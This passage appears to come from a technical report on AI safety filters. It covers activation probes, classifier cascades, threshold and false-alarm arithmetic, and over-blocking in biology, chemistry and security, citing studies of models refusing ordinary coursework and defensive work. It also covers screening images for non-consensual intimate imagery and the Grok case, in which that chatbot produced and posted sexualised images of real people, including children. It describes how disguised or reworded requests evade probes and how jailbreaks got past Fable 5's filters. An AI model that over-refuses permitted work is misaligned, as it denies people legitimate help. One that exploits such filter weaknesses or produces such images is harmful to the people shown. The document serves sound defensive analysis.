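$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}\exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

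The temperature τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. As τ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and at very large values all tokens count equally. The team set τ to 1.

In an invented example of this effect, a probe's smoothed scores at four points in an exchange are −4, −4, −4 and 3. The first three indicate no harm, and the last strongly indicates harm. The table shows the penalty for these scores if the exchange is harmful and if it isn't.

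| Exchange | Ordinary average penalty | Softmax-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

For the harmful exchange, the ordinary average penalizes the probe for its low early scores, while the weighted loss barely does, because 99.7% of the weight falls on the last score, which was right. For the harmless exchange, the weighted loss penalizes the false alarm about four times as heavily as the average does. The weighted loss suits streaming, where one high score ends the answer regardless of the low scores before it. Weighting by the size of the score regardless of its sign would not work, because it would also penalize confident "harmless" scores in a harmless opening.

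Anthropic's team also tried the earlier classifier's method of gradually shifting to the highest score so far, but the softmax-weighted loss did better. Smoothing and weighting each helped on their own, and combining them worked best.

To compare the probe with external classifiers, the team tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had kept out of training, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe, which read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, let fewer attacks through than the cascade's lightweight first stage and almost matched the second stage while using a tiny fraction of the compute. However, it flagged more harmless science requests.

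The attacks in this test were fixed, and the team counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared. The team acknowledges that this may understate how many attacks succeeded. The problem could be worse for a probe than for the first-generation output classifier, because the weighted loss removes most of the penalty for detecting harm late.

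### Probe and classifier together

The best results came from averaging the probe's score with that of the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The combination let fewer attacks through than either alone, or than a pair of external classifiers. The probe and the external classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two external classifiers did, so the probe and the classifier are less likely to miss the same attack. The team chose the best weighting for each pair on the test set itself, which inflates the combined scores somewhat, but a plain average did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

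The production system runs the probe on every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the external classifier reads the exchange as well, and the system decides on a weighted sum of their raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the weighted sum is −0.25, or a 44% probability of harm. If the classifier's score is 1 instead, the sum is 1.55, or 82%. A high probe score can therefore partly offset a mildly negative classifier score, which could not happen in a cascade that requires both stages to flag an exchange separately. An exchange that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the classifier.

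Throughout December 2025, the team ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in a "shadow" deployment, scoring real exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

These figures fit the compute formula well. With a probe as the first stage, $c_1$ is close to zero, and the cascade uses about 0.055 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The earlier cascade's figure was 0.433, almost eight times as much, which is close to the eightfold reduction the team reports.

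| System | Model guarded | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
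| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The compute column is the most reliable. It gives each system's compute relative to the rebuilt first generation, not as a share of the compute used to run the chatbot. Anthropic estimates the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of compute if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. This roughly matches the table, since 3.5% of the original system's 23.7% overhead is 0.8%.

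The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are so small. If the final system were no more robust than the first, attackers should have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. If discoveries are independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with nearly 19 expected at the old rate. Reading the whole exchange therefore probably helps, but the drop from 0.00878 to 0.00505 vulnerabilities per thousand queries rests on a single discovery and could easily be luck.

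The comparison is also uneven because the systems guarded different models and faced different amounts of attack effort. The team thinks the difference in models matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust a guarded system is. The final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

For the last two systems, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, and shifted rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The practice material should have made the attackers more effective, so the newer systems may have passed a harder test than the table suggests. On the other hand, the discovery rate depends partly on how participants work. Someone who sends thousands of automated variations lowers it without making the filter any safer.

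The refusal figures are less impressive than they first appear. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The new architecture mainly saves compute. The 0.05% includes every exchange the system would refuse, rightly or wrongly, so the share refused by mistake must be somewhat lower.

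### OpenAI's topic filter and safety reasoner

The cascade that OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra starts differently, with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation relates to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, determines where the answer falls in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so a topic filter should miss fewer attacks that present a dangerous question as a legitimate one. To get past it, an attacker has to hide the subject altogether. But the filter also escalates ordinary biology homework and routine security work to the second stage, a reasoning model that takes a lot of compute to run. Both $e$ and $c_2$ in the formula therefore tend to be larger than in Anthropic's design.

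OpenAI has also moved towards probes, with the *activation classifiers* it has used since GPT-5.6 Sol. When they detect that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses its output while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. A false alarm at this stage briefly delays the answer. OpenAI reserves this arrangement for higher-risk uses and has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

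For Astra, the topic stage also combines activation-based classifiers with an updated version of the older topical classifiers, and escalates a conversation if any of them flags it. This makes the first stage less likely to miss something but gives the second stage more work.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a safeguarded configuration of Astra with harmful and benign biology requests. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%. The test counted the model's own refusals together with the filters' blocks, so it can't show how much of the change came from the monitors.

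### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind has tested probes on much longer inputs than Anthropic used in its probe comparison, which limited exchanges to 20,000 tokens. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because including long ones raised the training cost 22-fold, and then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

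A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of long-context attacks, because a few high-scoring tokens barely change the average. If 50 tokens in 900,000 score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is still −0.999. Using the single highest score instead avoids this problem but can cause false positives, since a million ordinary tokens give many chances for one to score high by accident.

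The probe the team selected takes a middle course. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt and computes a weighted average within each window, in which learned *attention weights* $\alpha_j$ determine how much each token's score $v_j$ counts. The result for the window ending at token *t* is

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where *w* is the window's length, and the highest window average becomes the score for the whole prompt. A short harmful passage can then stand out however much text surrounds it, while a single odd token cannot do so as easily.

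The table shows error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to act as a classifier. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another model rewrote to look innocent.

| Detector | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
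| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest scores | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, best ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe largely solves the problem of length, but it still misses a quarter of the attacks that build up over several turns and over two fifths of the disguised ones. These misses bear on Anthropic's claim for probes that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its output. In Google's tests, rewriting a request often got it past the probe, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google's results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Google's probes read only the prompt, while Anthropic's also follow the answer. Cyber requests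 are also especially hard for any detector.

Google's cascade uses two thresholds, while Anthropic's uses one. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the cases in between to a larger model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, and one combination beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The comparisons also depend on the team's priorities, because its overall error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, which favours detectors that rarely flag ordinary traffic.

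Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

### What the newest models run

Anthropic's red-team results are for the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the company now has to guard considerably more capable models. Its safety documents for these models describe what the filters block in more detail than how they are built. Anthropic wrote that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that its filters now let anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. These filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than those on the less capable Opus 5.

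Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company had extended Fable's biological safeguards to that model. The company also gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives. Developers evidently still have to choose between missing attacks and blocking users, even though classification now takes less compute.

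OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models, like Astra, need strong safeguards because the company places them at its "Critical" level for cyber capability. According to thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. Developers who train filters for one model therefore can't assume that the next model will refuse as reliably.

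In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing across three Anthropic products, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's (about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests that are no longer blocked must have been false alarms or borderline cases, but the drop alone isn't evidence of this, because a filter that misses more attacks also blocks fewer requests.

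## False alarms, thresholds and dual-use requests

Harmful exchanges are so rare on a large service that even a very accurate filter is wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges a day and one in a million is harmful, so 100 are harmful. A filter with 95% recall flags 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it also flags about 50,000 harmless ones. Only 95 of the roughly 50,095 flagged exchanges, or 0.19%, are harmful.

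With π for the harmful share of traffic, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Better recall hardly helps, since only 0.20% of the filter's flags would be correct even if it caught all 100 harmful exchanges. That percentage depends far more on the false-alarm rate, *f*, and the share of exchanges that are harmful, π. Among accounts the company already suspects, where perhaps one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, about two thirds of the same filter's flags would be correct. The true π is hard to know because a company learns only of harmful exchanges that some check has caught.

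### Moving the threshold

The table continues the example with invented figures for four thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.0005% | 50 | 500 | 9.1% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0.005% | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 50,000 | 0.19% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 500,000 | 0.02% |

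As the threshold falls, each additional harmful exchange caught comes with more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 15 more harmful exchanges, with 3,000 additional false alarms for each one. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 catches only four more, with 112,500 additional false alarms for each one.

Whether a 0.19% hit rate is acceptable depends on what the company does with a flag. Blocking at a threshold of 0.5 denies one user in 2,000 an answer, which most people will never notice. Banning every flagged account would punish more than 500 innocent users for each guilty one. Reviewing every flag by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 4,200 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 500 people. If a second classifier kept 95% of the true flags and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 590 flags a day would remain, 90 of them correct, and six people could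 review them all. A company can therefore block answers based on a weak signal, but it needs a much stronger one before it acts against a person.

Anthropic uses an even noisier signal only for review. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude assesses a conversation right after answering, and the assessment can send it to offline review but can't block anything. On Fable 5, these assessments catch 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. In the example above, 1% would mean a million false flags a day. Reviewers could use a list that long only by working in order of priority, and the assessments include a priority level.

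### Calibrating on ordinary chats

To set a threshold, a developer can run the filter on a large collection of ordinary chats, sort them by their highest score, and choose the threshold so that a chosen share scores above it. For a target of 0.1% on a million chats, the threshold is roughly the thousandth-highest score. The developer then measures how many known attacks score above it. The collection has to be large because 0.1% of 10,000 chats is only ten, and chance could easily make that count five or fifteen.

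A refusal rate measured on a benchmark holds only for traffic that resembles the benchmark. Anthropic set its rebuilt first-generation filter and its exchange classifier to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, both refused less than that, and the filter refused about twice as much as the exchange classifier. The two guarded different models, whose users may have asked for different things.

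A low overall block rate can hide a very high rate in a small group. If biologists send 0.1% of all exchanges and the filter blocks 40% of theirs, that adds only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate. If it blocks one in 10,000 exchanges from everyone else, the overall rate is still only about 0.05%. A benchmark of ordinary chats contains few requests from a virology lab, so a developer who wants to know how often the filter blocks virologists has to test it on requests from their work.

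### Over-blocking in biology, chemistry and security

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked almost all biology queries. That month, a pseudonymous tester gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test set, and reported the results in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked 11 of 15 in virology and 17 of 30 in college chemistry and medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With so few questions, the difference between the high-school biology and virology results could be due to chance, but the filter clearly did not distinguish coursework from research.

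Users quickly noticed the false alarms. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who complained that the word "cancer" set off the filter. The news site Silicon Canals reported that the model could not explain what a prion is without handing over to a weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

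Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with an imprecise biology filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, retrained the classifier, and found that about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to the weaker Opus 5. Students and doctors benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development. The 85% figure covers requests the classifier blocked, not harmful ones it missed, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive boundary.

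*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests requests closer to professional work. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design tasks that differ mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a toxin or protein from one of the most tightly controlled agents. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the harmless versions and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, while both refused every task in the riskiest group. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the stricter model was no better at detecting harm, but their test can't establish this because it contains no disguised requests, and a stricter filter is mostly useful against those. The tasks in the riskiest group also have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them blocks legitimate work.

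Better separation of harmless and risky tasks seems possible. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless tasks and 81.7% of the riskiest ones. Like the Claude models, it also refused every request in a separate, openly harmful set. These figures cover each company's whole service, including filters and trained refusals. However, 99.8% of the Claude refusals fell under the same policy reason, which suggests a filter with a few standard replies.

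For chemistry, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, asked 13 models 800 plain questions about molecules, such as their weight or number of rings. Fable 5 refused 38 at its lowest reasoning effort and 75 at its highest, or 4.8% and 9.4%. The three work for a company that is automating chemical synthesis, so they have an interest in fewer refusals. They also tested requests to make molecules ranging from harmless compounds to nerve agents, and scored each model by

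$$A = \sqrt{c\,q}$$

where *c* is the share of harmless requests it answered and *q* the share of controlled ones it refused. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that answers everything. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of harmless requests and scored about 23%. Fable 5 scored about 84%, just behind GPT-5.5 at 85%, and on less familiar designer drugs it led by 80% to 67%. Its strictness in chemistry is therefore fairly well aimed, though a chemist who loses one routine question in ten or twenty will still find it a nuisance.

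The best data on how often models refuse security staff come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for requests to harden systems and 34.3% for requests to analyse malware, but zero for requests to read logs. The models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other prompts.

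The models refused 21.8% of prompts from students who stated that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of permission from the same prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves probably caused some of the refusals. Attackers also claim to be authorised, and a model that has learned this may treat the claim as a warning sign. The study measured trained refusals in models from 2024, so its percentages don't apply to current filters.

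The evidence on false alarms in Fable 5 is mostly complaints. *False Positives*, a trade-press article from July 2026, describes C, C++ and Rust developers whose routine work went to the older model, in one case a search for unused code. Words in a project's files such as "hook" and "unsafe", an ordinary Rust keyword, could be enough to trigger the switch. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output, but not for cyber requests blocked at that stage. It says the categories it charges for had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, which implies that the rate for cyber was higher.

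### The four cyber categories and the safety margin

A *dual-use* request is one that serves both harmful and legitimate work. Anthropic has published detailed lists for the four categories that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, tampering with logs | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
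| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The first category includes some legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network, but Anthropic blocks both because real attackers use them so often. Some distinctions are very fine. Debugging malware is prohibited while reverse-engineering it is benign, although a user doing either may paste in the same code and ask how it works.

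The *safety margin* is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers also block. It covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it expected users to find the wider margin frustrating.

A safety margin, set by lowering the blocking threshold, catches harmful requests that the classifier scores too low, including disguised ones. In an invented example, a disguise lowers the score of a request for an exploit from 0.60 to 0.45, which gets it past a threshold of 0.50 but not one of 0.30. The same disguise might lower the score of a routine search for bugs from 0.40 to 0.25 and get it past the lower threshold too, but the answer would do little damage. A weak jailbreak thus tends to reach only material that Anthropic blocked as a precaution. According to Anthropic, the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June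 2026 was of this minor kind. The classifier Anthropic trained in response flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

The margin also makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. A blocked debugging request is a false positive if the standard is actual harm, but not if the standard is what the designers meant the filter to block. A false positive rate is hard to interpret unless the developer states which standard it used.

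### How wide the margin should be

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage if it gets through and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile if

$$p\,H > (1-p)\,B, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{H}{B} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier table, the average flag has a *p* of 0.19%, so a miss has to be at least 526 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the flag. For the extra flags from lowering the threshold to 0.3, a miss has to be 112,500 times as bad. Disagreements about the margin are mostly about *H* and *B*.

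Critics of wide margins think *B* is larger than it looks. Campbell and colleagues argue that the burden falls on defenders, since attackers can turn to models without safeguards. Someone fending off an intrusion has no time to rephrase a question, and an automated agent may not be able to. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, point out that small defensive benefits add up over many users. They also found that strictness doesn't guarantee safety. Three leading models refused a request to collect passwords from cloud storage and erase the logs, then complied when only the introduction had changed. Linder and colleagues recommend that developers ignore a request's stated purpose and judge its technical content by criteria such as how much it helps an attacker and how often legitimate users need it.

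The case for a wide margin depends on *H*. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make biological weapons serious help that is unavailable elsewhere. Helping such a person could be catastrophic, and their requests can look innocent because legitimate research also involves toxins and pathogens. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* adds that someone can divide a project into dozens of tasks that each look harmless. A narrow margin would let most of those tasks through.

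Both arguments are sound, but for different requests. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, blocking it prevents little damage, so *H* is small however alarming the request sounds. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the June bypass. That is a reason to keep the margin narrow for routine bug-finding and debugging. It doesn't apply to help that only the strongest models can give. For that help, even a ratio of 112,500 may be justified, because one successful biological attack could kill a great many people.

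### Alternatives to refusal

Routing a blocked request to a weaker model reduces *B* to the difference between the two models' answers, which makes a wide margin easier to defend. Rerouting works less well for automated software. Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface must turn on the fallback themselves; otherwise, a blocked request stops. Weidener and colleagues note that one refusal in a chain of steps can end the whole job. Even in the chat app, someone who switches back to Fable 5 may trigger the filter again, because the original request is still in the conversation.

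Anthropic also tried a hidden safeguard against people using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's reasoning that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. But a user who doesn't know about the safeguard can't tell why an answer is poor, or report a mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised after protests. The company warned that users might see more false alarms.

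Verified access changes *p* instead, because a request for an exploit is much less likely to be malicious when it comes from a security firm the company has vetted. A claim of permission typed into the prompt can't do this, since anyone can type it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. The filters blocked all 50 attempts for ordinary users, 46 at the tier for defensive work, and none at the tier for professional attack testing, where the model completed 34. The tasks simulate attacks, so Anthropic largely intended the 46 blocks, and they don't show how often that tier hinders an ordinary defender.

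## Screening generated images for non-consensual intimate imagery

A sexual image needs the consent of the person shown, who is usually not the customer and may not know the image exists. Vetting the customer, as a company can do before it unlocks a model for a security firm, therefore usually can't establish consent. The company running the generator has to judge from the prompt, any uploaded photograph and the finished image.

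### From prompt to finished picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a typical order of checks. A language model first checks the written request against the company's policies and refuses it if it breaks them. A monitor trained to reason about both text and pictures then examines the prompt together with any picture the user has uploaded, because a holiday photograph and an instruction to change someone's clothes can be harmless separately but harmful in combination. Exchange classifiers for text exist for much the same reason. The generator then makes the image, and the monitor examines it before the user sees it.

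The early checks avoid generating pictures that the company would have to throw away. The final check, on the finished picture, is harder to fool with clever wording, like an output classifier for text, and it also catches nudity that nobody asked for. Screening a picture is easier than filtering streaming text because the system can hold back the whole picture until the check is finished.

Video adds a choice about how many frames to examine. OpenAI's *Sora 2*, the system card for the company's video generator, covers checks on prompts, frames of the finished video and transcripts of its audio. Suppose a filter examines one frame every *s* seconds, and a harmful passage lasts *d* seconds, with *d* no longer than *s*. If the classifier recognises a harmful frame with probability *r*, the chance of catching the passage is

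$$P(\text{caught}) = r\,\frac{d}{s}$$

A classifier that checks one frame a second with a recall of 95% has only a 38% chance of catching a harmful passage lasting 0.4 seconds. Checking ten frames a second would put about four frames inside the passage, but a ten-second clip would then need 100 checks. If each check had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging a harmless frame, and the errors were independent, almost 10% of harmless clips would trigger a false alarm. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but the developer still has to balance catching short harmful passages against compute and false alarms.

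### How a classifier scores a picture

An image classifier usually starts with an encoder, a network that turns the picture into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds of numbers that summarises its content. Pictures of similar things get similar lists. Some encoders learn from pictures paired with captions, so they can place a phrase such as "a naked person" in the same numerical space as the pictures. The filter can then measure how close a picture is to a concept, generally by cosine similarity:

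$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

Here *v* is the picture's embedding and *u* is the concept's. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. For example, an invented picture with the embedding (3, 4, 0) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, to a nudity concept at (4, 3, 0), and 16/25, or 0.64, to a beach concept at (0, 4, 3). A filter with a threshold of 0.9 for nudity would block the picture. Real similarities lie much closer together, so developers have to tune the threshold for each concept.

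Alternatively, a developer can train a classifier to recognise a category from labelled pictures. The classifier works like a linear probe, but its input is the picture's embedding instead of a language model's activations. This takes more work, but the developer can draw the line where the policy requires, for example between swimwear and underwear. A reasoning monitor like OpenAI's can also apply a written policy to the prompt and picture together.

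### Stand-ins for consent

Since no score for the picture can reveal consent, a filter has to look instead for signs that a sexual picture shows a real person. Let *S* mean that the requested or finished picture is sexual, *U* that the user uploaded a photograph of someone, *N* that the prompt names a real individual, and *F* that the system recognises a face. A simple rule is

$$\text{block} \iff S \text{ and } (U \text{ or } N \text{ or } F)$$

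Each sign has its own blind spots.

| Sign | What it catches | What it misses | Harmless use it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity or undressing (*S*) | Explicit pictures, however the user worded the request | Humiliating pictures of people who are still partly dressed | Art, medicine, sex education |
| Uploaded photograph (*U*) | Edits of private individuals | Likenesses made without an upload | Adults editing pictures of themselves |
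| Named individual (*N*) | Requests for celebrities | Private people, whose names mean nothing to the model | Fiction whose characters share a famous name |
| Recognised face (*F*) | Famous people whom the prompt doesn't name | Anyone missing from the reference collection | Consenting lookalikes |

The last two mostly protect famous people. A company would need a database of ordinary people's faces to recognise everyone else, which would itself be a serious intrusion. The uploaded photograph is therefore the most useful sign for private individuals. OpenAI at first took the strictest approach to uploads, launching Sora 2 with no video uploads and with restrictions on uploads that showed a photorealistic person.

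The company later relaxed this. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* explains that users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after attesting that the people in them had agreed. This makes users answerable if they lie, but it is weak evidence of consent because an abuser can attest as easily as anyone else. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI moderated these videos more strictly than those made with its "character" feature, which lets people register their own likeness and decide who may use it. OpenAI set even tighter limits for pictures of children and people who look young. Stricter moderation of uploads makes sense because a registered likeness comes with some evidence of consent from the person depicted.

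### What OpenAI's tests measured

To test ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and ran them through the whole system. Each prompt could end in a harmless picture, a block or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. Images 2.5 consists of two models, Sunburst and Flare, and OpenAI also tested the older Images 2.0 for comparison.

| Model | Sexual prompts: harmless picture | Sexual prompts: blocked | Sexual prompts: unsafe picture shown | "Other" prompts: unsafe picture shown |
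|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% | 2.08% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% | 1.53% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.64% |

Across all categories, Sunburst produced a harmless picture for 77% of the hostile prompts. For sexual prompts the figure was only about 10%, so safety in this category depends almost entirely on blocking.

The rates of 2.07% and 0.52% are consistent with a set of only 193 sexual prompts, of which four got through on the old model and one on Sunburst. With one failure in 193, the true rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be nearly 3%. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant. The prompts were also fixed, so the test doesn't measure what a persistent user could achieve by rewording them.

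The results are even less informative about NCII specifically. The sexual category doesn't separate real people from invented ones, and the "other" category combines compromising pictures of real people with religious satire and jailbreak attempts. A filter could do well on pornography in general but badly on intimate images of a classmate, and neither column would show the difference.

Stricter safeguards can increase wrongful refusals, as an earlier OpenAI test shows. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports an evaluation of the image generator built into GPT-4o, using thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploaded images. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided unsafe output 96.9% of the time and avoided refusing acceptable requests 89.9% of the time. Letting the chat model refuse as well raised the first figure to 97.5% but lowered the second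 to 83.0%. Unsafe output therefore fell by 0.6 percentage points, while wrongful refusals rose by 6.9 points. That trade-off may still be worthwhile for intimate images of real people, but the test covered every category of harm at once. The figures aren't comparable with those for the newer models because OpenAI later changed how it judges harmful outcomes, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card.

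### Grok

The largest known failure of this kind involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and a short instruction, and get back a sexualised version. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users had Grok show children as well as adults undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes physically hurt. Grok itself posted the resulting images on X.

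The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the start of the surge in sexualised images to 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. Citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, the article reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) gives the CCDH's own, higher estimate of about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly three a second. The CCDH extrapolated from a sample, and it counted men and children as well as women, which probably explains most of the difference.

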